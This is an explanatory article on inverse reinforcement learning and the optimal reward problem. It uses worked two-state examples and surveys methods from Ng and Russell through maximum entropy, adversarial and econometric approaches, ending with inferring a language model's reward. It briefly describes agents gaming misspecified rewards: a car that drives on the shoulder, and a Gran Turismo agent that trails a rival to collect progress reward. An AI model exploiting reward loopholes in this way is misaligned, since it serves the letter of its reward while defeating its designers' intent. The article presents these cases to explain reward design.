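# Inferring reward functions from behaviour and searching for reward functions that produce good behaviour

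## What is a reward function, and what are the two ways of finding one?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or transition that an agent goes through. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program tries out actions and learns to maximise the sum of these numbers. The reward function therefore defines the task. A robot that earns points for moving forward may learn to walk, but it would learn something else if it earned them for standing still. Most work in the field takes the reward function as given and studies how to maximise it.

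Researchers have developed two ways of finding a reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches a demonstrator, a person or agent who already performs the task, and infers which reward function would explain the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the optimal reward problem, a designer looks for the reward function that makes a particular agent do best by the designer's chosen standard. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the idea to explain how evolution might have shaped the rewards of animals, and *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) recast it as a problem for people who build artificial agents.

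### Markov decision processes

Both problems rest on the same mathematical description of a task, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, which has five parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions a, the things it can do;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
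- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the number the agent receives for that transition;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Some authors leave out the next state and write R(s, a). *Reinforcement Learning* treats the two forms as interchangeable, which they are for finding the best behaviour, because only the average reward over the possible next states matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) keeps the next state and points out that the choice affects which reward functions count as equivalent.

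The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step is worth 0.9 now, and the same reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value V_π(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows π from then on. The Bellman equation ties them together:

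Q_π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( R(s, a, s′) + γ V_π(s′) ), summing over next states s′

V_π(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q_π(s, a), summing over actions a

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The value of a state is the average value of its actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. This replaces a sum over an endless future with a set of equations, one for each state.

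An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Its values, written here as V and Q without a subscript, satisfy the same equations but with a maximum over actions instead of an average, so V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s. A task can have several optimal policies, but they all have the same V and Q.

### A two-state example

Suppose a task has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". "Stay" always keeps the agent in its current state, and "switch" always moves it to the other state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that starts in B and 0 for each step that starts in A, whichever action it takes. The discount factor is 0.9.

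The best plan is to move to B and stay there. An agent that starts in B receives 1 on every step, so V(B) = 10. An agent that starts in A receives 0 on its first step, when it switches to B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action values follow from the Bellman equation.

| State | Action | Pays now | Leads to | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| A | switch | 0 | B | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
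| B | stay | 1 | B | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| B | switch | 1 | A | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |

Staying in A earns nothing but still has a value of 8.1, because that value assumes that the agent makes this one mistake and behaves perfectly afterwards, so the mistake only delays its rewards. One mistake lowers the value by 0.9 in either state, from 9 to 8.1 in A and from 10 to 9.1 in B. Lasting bad behaviour lowers it much more. An agent that tosses a coin on every step has a value of 4.5 in A and 5.5 in B, and an agent that stays in A for ever has a value of 0 there.

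### Softmax policies

An optimal policy never takes the worse action, however small the difference. People and animals do not behave like that, and an observer who assumed that they did could make no sense of a single slip. Many researchers therefore assume a softmax policy, which takes better actions exponentially more often but does not always take the best one:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b

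The inverse temperature, β, sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Only differences between action values matter, because a constant added to every Q in a state cancels out of the fraction. In the two-state example the difference is 0.9 in both states, so the agent takes the better action 71% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 5. As β approaches 0, the figure approaches 50%.

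How much an observer can infer about a reward from behaviour depends heavily on whether that behaviour is exactly optimal or softmax. Suppose B gave a reward of 2 per step instead of 1. An optimal agent would behave exactly as before, but a softmax agent with β = 1 would choose the better action 86% of the time instead of 71%. An observer who knows β could therefore infer something about the size of the reward from the softmax agent's behaviour.

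The name "softmax" covers two different policies, which Skalse and colleagues keep apart. The formula above, with Q taken from the optimal policy, gives the Boltzmann-rational policy. An agent of this kind rates each action as if it were going to act perfectly from the next step on, and then chooses noisily anyway. The maximal causal entropy policy comes from an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight 1/β. Its values satisfy a "soft" Bellman equation, in which a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one:

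V_soft(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a)), summing over actions a

In this soft model, the agent's values account for the randomness of its own future actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) identifies the model as common to IRL and dynamic discrete choice, a framework for inferring people's preferences from sequences of decisions.

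In the two-state example with β = 1, the soft values are about 12.4 for A and 13.4 for B. They are higher than 9 and 10 because of the bonus, but they still differ by 1, so both policies take the better action 71% of the time. The policies match in this simple task, but they would differ if each switch reduced the agent's reward by 0.5. The Boltzmann-rational agent would then leave A on 70% of its steps there, and the maximal causal entropy agent on 65%.

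### One reward, two roles

Sorg observes that designers normally use a single reward function both as their measure of how well the agent has done and as the signal for the agent's learning or planning algorithm. This assumes that the agent's goals should be the same as the designer's.

The assumption is natural if a reward function is simply the way to write a goal down. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They start from preferences over histories, the full sequences of what an agent observes and does, and prove that a reward function can express those preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of rational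 choice, one of which rules out circular preferences. The fifth is that delaying two histories by putting the same event in front of both must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor of at most 1, which serves as the discount. Bowling and colleagues extend the result to the case in which a designer holds the goal and a separate agent pursues it.

Their theorem determines whether some reward function can express a given goal, but a particular agent may not do best when it receives that function. A real agent may be bounded, meaning it cannot fully optimise its reward because it has limited time, planning depth or memory, or an inaccurate model of its surroundings. Sorg therefore distinguishes the designer's objective, which the designer uses to judge behaviour, from the agent reward, the function that the agent learns or plans with. Singh and colleagues had made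 the same distinction between an animal's evolutionary fitness and its reward.

When the objective and the agent's reward differ, a designer may be unable to state the objective, or may know it and still not know what reward to give the agent.

### Inferring a reward

Driving shows why an objective can be hard to state. In Sorg's example, the designer of a self-driving car starts by punishing crashes and rewarding arrival at the destination. The designer may not consider whether to penalize speeding, driving on the shoulder or changing lanes too often until the car drives along the shoulder because nothing penalizes it. Even a complete list of aims would not be enough. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difficulty to weighting the aims, since a driver has to trade them off against one another and few people could say exactly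 how.

Specialists also have trouble designing reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applies them to published work in the field, and finds flaws in almost all of it.

Many people can drive well, however, even if they cannot write down what they are aiming for, and IRL makes use of that. Let π_D be the demonstrator's policy, and let f be the behavioural model, the observer's assumption about how a reward function turns into actions. The inference problem is then:

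find R such that f(R) = π_D

The model f might return an optimal policy or one of the softmax policies. In practice the observer sees a finite set of demonstrations, not the policy itself, so *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the aim as finding the reward parameters that best explain the expert's observed behaviour.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Ng and Russell wanted to infer reward functions both to give artificial agents a reward to learn from and to model how humans and animals learn. For the second purpose, the reward function is what the researcher wants to find, so a policy that only copies the behaviour is not enough. Copying is often easier when the goal is to build a working agent, but Ng and Russell argued that a reward function usually describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does.

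The equation can have many solutions. In the two-state task, the demonstrator might always leave A and always stay in B. If the observer assumes this behaviour is optimal, rewards of 1 and 2 per step in B both fit. Both *Principles of Robot Autonomy* and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* call the problem ill-posed for this reason.

### Choosing a reward

In chess, by contrast, the objective is easy to state, since the designer wants the program to win as often as possible. The obvious reward function gives a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss. Sorg points out that such feedback is very sparse. A game can run to dozens of moves before any reward arrives, so planning takes a lot of computation and a learning algorithm has little information to learn from. It might help to also reward the program for capturing the opponent's queen, even though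 the designer does not care about queens. But if the reward for captures is too large, the program may chase pieces and lose games.

Sparse reward seems to hurt more in some cases than in others. Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem* that the system that mastered the board game Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step, which was enough when combined with deep learning and search. When OpenAI tried a win-or-lose reward on its agent for the video game Dota, training was about ten times slower than with a reward that also counted intermediate signs of progress. The games and the agents both differed, so comparing the two cases does not show why the results differed. But the Dota comparison is direct evidence that the choice of reward can matter even when the objective is clear.

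Sorg states the designer's problem in one formula, given here in slightly adapted notation:

R_best = arg max over R in ℛ of E( U(h) ), where h is the history that results when agent G(R) acts in environment M

ℛ is the set of reward functions the designer will consider, G(R) is the agent running on reward R, and U(h) is the designer's score for the history h. The formula scores behaviour by the designer's objective, not by the agent's own return, so a reward matters only through the behaviour it produces. If ℛ includes the designer's objective, written as a reward function, the best reward in ℛ is guaranteed to score at least as well as the usual practice of giving the agent that objective.

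The two-state example shows how the guarantee could lead to an improvement. Suppose the designer wants the agent to spend its time in B, but the agent considers only the next reward. Both actions in A give an immediate reward of 0, so the designer's own reward function gives this agent no reason to leave A.

Sorg's formula takes U as known. He assumes that designers understand their own preferences, and sets aside the problem of discovering them, which he connects to IRL. He uses a single environment, while Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward over a range of possible environments. Sorg shows that the two versions are equivalent, because a single environment can begin with a random draw that decides which of the possible environments the agent faces. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same two-level structure, in which a designer optimises over the results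 of an agent's own optimisation. It treats the designer as a leader and the learning agents as followers, and allows for followers that have several optimal policies to choose from.

Designers often do this kind of search by hand. Mathewson describes how Sony AI trained an agent to race in the video game Gran Turismo, at first rewarding it for progress around the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent, collecting its progress reward without risking a collision. The team saw this and added a reward for overtaking.

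## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward from behaviour?

The equation f(R) = π_D usually has many solutions, so an observer who has chosen a behavioural model f still needs a way to select among the rewards that fit. Researchers have proposed several methods since 2000, most of them to address a weakness in an earlier one.

### Linear programming

Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the simplest case, they assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally, that the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the transition probabilities, and that the reward depends only on the state.

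To keep the notation short, number the actions in each state so that action 1 is the one the demonstrator takes. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under action 1, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Pₐ is the same table for some other action a. R and V list the reward and the value of every state. The derivation, which Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out, starts from the definition of an optimal policy:

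1. Action 1 is optimal if its action value is at least as high as that of any alternative: R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₐV.
2. R appears on both sides, because a state pays the same whichever action the agent takes. Cancelling it and dividing by γ leaves P₁V ≥ PₐV. In words, the demonstrator's action leads to states that are at least as valuable on average.
3. The demonstrator always takes action 1, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
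4. Putting this into step 2 gives the condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every alternative action a

The demonstrator's policy is optimal for R if and only if R meets this condition. In the two-state example, suppose the demonstrator always leaves A and stays in B. Then V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). From either state, the demonstrator's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so the condition is V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A).

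A reward of 0 in both states satisfies the condition. R = 0 does so in every task, because it makes the left-hand side 0. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every policy optimal. A reward of 5 in both states also makes every policy optimal.

Ng and Russell therefore add two preferences and let a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, pick the reward that satisfies them best:

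maximise Σ min over a of [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ |R(s)|, with both sums over states

subject to the condition above and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state

The first sum is the margin, which measures how much better the demonstrator's action is than the next best one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a good candidate reward should clearly separate the demonstrator's policy from the others. The λ term penalises large rewards and tends to set most of them to exactly 0, which keeps the answer simple. The limit R_max is necessary because doubling every reward would otherwise double the margin.

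With R_max = 1 and λ = 1, the programme returns −1 for A and +1 for B in the two-state example, but the demonstrator's actual reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The actual reward has half the margin and half the penalty, so it scores 1 while the programme's answer scores 2. If λ rises above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the programme returns 0 for both states. The answer depends on preferences that Ng and Russell chose for convenience, and the demonstrator's behaviour provides no evidence for them.

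Komanduru and Honorio address a different weakness, which is that the observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities. A reward that makes the demonstrator optimal under the estimates may not do so under the true probabilities. They therefore look for the smallest reward under which the demonstrator's action beats every alternative by a margin of at least 1 in every state. For n states and k actions, they prove that this works with high probability once the number of samples is of the order of n² log(nk)/m², where m is the largest margin that a reward of total size 1 can achieve. If the demonstrator's action can at best tie with another, m is 0 and no finite number of samples is enough. Their method does not always single out one reward either. In the two-state example, rewards of 0 and 1 have the same margin and total size as rewards of −1 and 0.

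### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng sought a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's, and showed that they could find one without identifying the demonstrator's true reward.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). In driving, the features φ might record whether the car has just hit another and which lane it is in. The observer knows the features but not the weights w. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

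μ(π) = E( φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … )

The expected return of a policy is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return whatever the weights are. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its expected return is within ε of the demonstrator's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

The algorithm searches for such a policy in a loop:

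1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than ε.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer can inspect the list of policies and choose one, or mix several by drawing one at random at the start of each run.

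In the two-state example, let one feature mark A and the other mark B. A demonstrator who starts in A has feature expectations of 1 for A and 9 for B. If the algorithm begins with a policy that always stays in A, with feature expectations of 10 for A and 0 for B, the widest-margin weights are −0.71 for A and +0.71 for B. The optimal policy for those weights moves to B and stays there. This matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops with the right policy even though its weights are wrong.

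Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends after a limited number of rounds, and that with k features the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the observer has at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% certainty, that comes to about 1,750. The formula covers the worst case. One demonstration would be enough in the two-state task, where nothing happens by chance.

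Abbeel and Ng also tried the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all five. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the driver was colliding about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. The algorithm gave collisions a positive weight. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The algorithm gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, although a driver who never enters either lane shows no preference between them. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

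### Bayesian inference

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) infers a probability distribution over rewards, whereas linear programming and feature matching produce definite numbers even when there is little evidence. It assumes that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann-rational softmax policy rather than behaving perfectly, so an occasional action that is bad under a given reward makes that reward less probable without ruling it out.

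The observer starts with a prior P(R), which states how plausible each reward is before any evidence. Bayes' theorem then combines it with the probability of each observed action:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) × π_R(a₂ | s₂) × …

where π_R is the softmax policy for reward R. Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time.

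Suppose an observer of the two-state task knows that A's reward is 0 and β = 1, and considers it equally likely that B's reward is 0, 1 or 2. The demonstrator makes ten choices, seven of which lead to B.

| Reward in B | Chance of choosing B | Probability before | Probability after 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 23% |
| 1 | 71% | 33% | 53% |
| 2 | 86% | 33% | 23% |

Ten choices leave plenty of doubt about the reward. If the demonstrator made a hundred choices and 70 led to B, the probability that the reward is 1 would rise above 99.9%.

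The prior plays the role that the margin and the penalty played in the linear programme. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no information, and a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at 0, for tasks in which most states probably have zero reward. They prove that when the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. Using the penalty λ is therefore equivalent to assuming that most rewards are close to 0.

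An observer who has to act can use the average of the candidate rewards. For a fixed policy, the expected return is linear in R, so averaging the policy's return over the candidate rewards gives the same result as computing its return once with the average reward. The optimal policy for the average reward is therefore the best choice under uncertainty.

The drawback is the amount of computation, since the observer must find the optimal policy for each candidate reward to work out how likely the demonstrations are under it. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible rewards and visits each one roughly in proportion to its probability. Neighbouring rewards usually have the same or nearly the same optimal policy, so the algorithm can update the last policy instead of computing a new one from scratch.

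PolicyWalk recovered both the rewards and the policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm on random tasks with between 10 and 1,000 states. Ng and Russell's linear programme assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally, but one demonstrator in these tests had not finished learning and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation needed by calculating rewards from action values. This takes only one application of the Bellman equation, whereas calculating action values from a reward requires solving a planning problem. The algorithm explores possible sets of action values and computes the reward that each set implies. It scales better than PolicyWalk and also works in tasks with continuous states, such as positions and speeds.

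### Maximum entropy

Feature matching can leave the policy undetermined. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in A and tosses a coin on every step has feature expectations of 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. So does an agent that tosses a coin once, at the start, and then either moves to B for good or stays in A for ever. The two agents behave very differently, but under feature matching each counts as an equally good imitation of the other.

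In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) break such ties with the principle of maximum entropy. Of the ways of behaving that match the demonstrator's features, they choose the most random, because any other would add a preference that the demonstrations do not support. In the example, they would choose the agent that tosses a coin on every step.

When actions have certain outcomes, the principle leads to a simple formula. Let f(path) be the feature counts added up along a path, and let θ be the reward weights:

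P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

The observer then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log probability of the demonstrated paths is θ · f_D − log Z(θ), where f_D is the demonstrator's average feature count. The slope of log Z(θ) is the feature count that the model expects, so the gradient is:

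gradient = demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts

Fitting raises a feature's weight if the demonstrator encounters that feature more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if less often. Fitting stops when the predicted counts match the demonstrator's, at which point Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies.

For example, suppose an agent in the two-state task starts in A and makes two moves, and the only feature is the number of moves that end in B. The four possible paths have counts of 0, 1, 1 and 2. At θ = 0 they are equally likely, so the expected count is 1. If the demonstrator's average is 1.6, the gradient is 0.6 and θ should rise. At θ = 1 the expected count is 1.46 and the gradient has fallen to 0.14. At θ = 1.39 the expected count matches the demonstrator's average.

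The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to find how often the agent visits each state. They use these visit frequencies to calculate the expected feature counts.

To handle chance outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness in the transitions has little effect on behaviour. A later version uses causal entropy, in which each choice can depend only on what has happened so far, not on how later chance events will turn out. This version leads to the maximal causal entropy policy and the soft Bellman equation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of IRL.

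The choice between softmax models affects predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which three routes between two places are equally good, and two of the routes share their first stretch of road. A Boltzmann-rational driver is indifferent at the first junction, and so takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

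### An early test on taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on real driving in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. They described each route by 22 features, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind.

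They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the reward weights to a fifth of the remainder and tested the models on the other 7,403 trips. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
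| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann-rational, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated routes score higher than all others by a margin, which is hard when drivers are inconsistent. Maximum entropy performed best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. On the first measure, it led the Boltzmann-rational model by only about one percentage point and the fastest-route prediction by more than six. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning a reward from the drivers at all, rather than from the choice of softmax model.

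Route choice has since become the largest published application of IRL, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes it recommended were 16–24% better on their measure of quality.

### Adversarial methods

Ziebart and colleagues needed a list of features and a full model of the road network. Adversarial methods replace the list with a neural network and learn by letting an agent act in the environment. Their starting point is a contest between a reward and a policy, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write in roughly this form:

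min over R, max over π: (expected return of π under R) − (demonstrator's return under R) + (1/β) × (entropy of π)

For a given reward R, the inner step finds the policy that outscores the demonstrator by the most, with a bonus for randomness. The outer step looks for the reward that makes this advantage smallest, so that the demonstrator looks as close to optimal as possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that maximum causal entropy IRL and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, share this form.

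In GAIL, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's. The agent receives reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's, and the two train alternately. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm already worked this way, since its reward weights separate the demonstrator from the policies found so far.

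GAIL is a way of copying behaviour more than a way of finding a reward. Once the agent imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the best the discriminator can do is to give every action a probability of 1/2, and a constant score contains no information about what the demonstrator wants. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes the form of the discriminator to keep that information:

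D(s, a) = exp(g(s, a)) / ( exp(g(s, a)) + π(a | s) )

Here g is a learned function and π is the agent's policy. When D reaches 1/2 everywhere, g(s, a) equals log π(a | s), so g ranks the actions in each state as the demonstrator does. Fu and colleagues add further structure to g to extract a reward from it, and how well that can work depends on which rewards can be distinguished from behaviour.

### Returning the whole set

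Ng and Russell's condition describes every reward that makes the demonstrator optimal. Some researchers treat this whole set, called the feasible set, as the answer instead of choosing one reward from it. In the two-state example, the set contains all rewards with R(B) ≥ R(A).

The observer can then check whether a conclusion holds for every reward in the set. For example, moving to B is never a mistake under any of these rewards, but not all of them give a reward of 1 per step at B. Defining the set requires no margin, penalty or prior. However, the set includes R = 0 and every other reward that explains nothing, so an observer who needs a single reward to train an agent still has to pick one.

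Limited data make the set of compatible rewards uncertain. The observer may never have seen the demonstrator in some states, or may have only rough estimates of the transition probabilities. An algorithm then has to decide whether to keep every reward that might be compatible with the missing information or only those that certainly are.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists had built much the same model before the term IRL existed. In 1987 John Rust published a study of how the maintenance manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines, and estimated the costs that would explain those decisions. His approach, dynamic discrete choice, explains inconsistent behaviour differently from maximum entropy IRL. It assumes that the decision-maker always takes the best action, but that each action's value includes a random component, or shock, that the researcher cannot see. For example,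 the manager might have heard an odd noise from one engine.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models are equivalent. In the model with shocks, the decision-maker takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a) on each step, where ε(a) is the shock for action a. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice in economics, the probability of taking action a follows the softmax formula with β = 1. The expected value of the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a) is the log of the sum in that formula's denominator, plus a constant that is zero if the shocks average 0, so the values also satisfy the soft Bellman equation. A given reward therefore produces the same policy in both models, and no amount of data on states and actions can show whether a person chooses at random or responds to something the researcher cannot see.

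Economists and computer scientists usually want the reward for different purposes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of car taxes in Denmark, which have long been among the highest in the world. The tax had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do, so a model that only copied existing behaviour could not have predicted the effects. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred what car buyers value and simulated their choices under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions.

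The economists' estimation methods also differ. Rust's algorithm tries one set of reward parameters after another and solves the whole decision problem for each. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a shortcut that calculates differences in value directly from the choice probabilities. In the two-state example with β = 1, the demonstrator picks the better action 71% of the time. The log of the odds, log(0.71/0.29), is 0.9, which equals the difference between the two action values.

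### Recent work on estimation

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend this shortcut to large problems. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) split maximum entropy IRL into two standard tasks. A classifier estimates the policy by learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. A series of regressions then converts the log of that policy into a reward. Neither task involves adversarial training or repeated planning, so researchers can use ordinary machine-learning software for both.

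*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that the conversion is sometimes unnecessary, because the log of the demonstrator's policy can itself serve as a reward. It produces the same softmax behaviour as the true reward and the same difference in return between any two policies.

This holds in the two-state example. The demonstrator with β = 1 takes the better action with probability 0.711 and the worse one with probability 0.289. The logs of these probabilities are −0.341 and −1.241. Under this stand-in reward, an agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there collects −0.341 on every step, or −3.41 in total. An agent that never leaves A collects −12.41. The difference is 9, the same as under the true reward, where the two policies earn 9 and 0.

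Anyone who wants the reward itself has to add an assumption, such as the reward for one reference action in each state. The inferred reward depends heavily on this assumption. If an economist assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both states, the same behaviour implies a reward of 9 for moving from A to B and −9 for moving back. Given such an assumption, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* provides valid confidence intervals, even when flexible machine-learning models estimate the policy. Earlier methods generally offered either flexible models or reliable intervals, but not both. The paper's intervals account for errors from limited data, but not for the possibility that the assumption is wrong.

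A natural way to fit action values to a fixed set of recorded data is to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. But the data contain only one next state for each recorded action, and squaring turns the randomness of that next state into a bias. Kang and colleagues describe this problem and, in 2025, published an estimator that corrects for the bias and works with neural networks.

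Earlier guarantees for IRL had an error that shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. For rewards that are linear in known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n, both for the gap between the learned and demonstrated behaviour and for the squared error in the reward weights. A hundred times as many demonstrations therefore shrinks the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. They also prove that no method can do substantially better on the weights when outcomes are certain and the reward model is correct.

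Their result holds even if no reward in the chosen class fits the demonstrator exactly, and it does not require demonstrations that cover every state. However, its measure of error in the weights ignores any direction in which changing the weights would not change behaviour. Researchers had already proved a comparable 1/n rate for behavioural cloning, which copies actions directly without inferring a reward, so the new guarantee brings IRL level with cloning in this respect.

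Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also compare the adversarial contest with maximum likelihood, the approach that Rust and Ziebart used. The two give the same answer with unlimited data, and also with limited data if actions have deterministic outcomes. If outcomes are random, the contest is still a convex problem, so it has no false optima to get stuck in, but the maximum likelihood problem may not be convex.

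### Recovering a language model's reward

Language models offer an unusual test of IRL because the demonstrator is a program, and its developers may know the reward it was trained on. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model to people's choices, and tune the language model to score well on it. An outsider who has only the tuned model might use IRL to infer what the reward favoured.

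In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) inferred reward models from the outputs of language models of several sizes that had been tuned to avoid toxic text. The best of these reward models predicted human preferences correctly in more than 80% of cases. The team then used inferred rewards to tune new models, which did about as well as the originals on toxicity tests, or better.

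The experiment shows that a tuned model's outputs contain enough information to reproduce much of the effect of its training. It is weaker evidence that the inferred reward is the one the developers used, because toxicity is a fairly simple target and many scoring rules would separate toxic from harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues report that different rewards fitted the same behaviour.

A language model is in some ways an ideal demonstrator. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the outcome is certain because the token is added to the text. An observer with full access to the model can read off the probability of every token instead of estimating the policy from samples. The log of these probabilities is immediately a compatible reward, but it only restates what the model does.

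A copy of the model from before the tuning would help much more. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from its original behaviour. If π₀ is the original model, 1/β is the weight of the penalty, and the tuning finds the best possible trade-off, the reward for response y to prompt x is:

R(x, y) = (1/β) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + c(x)

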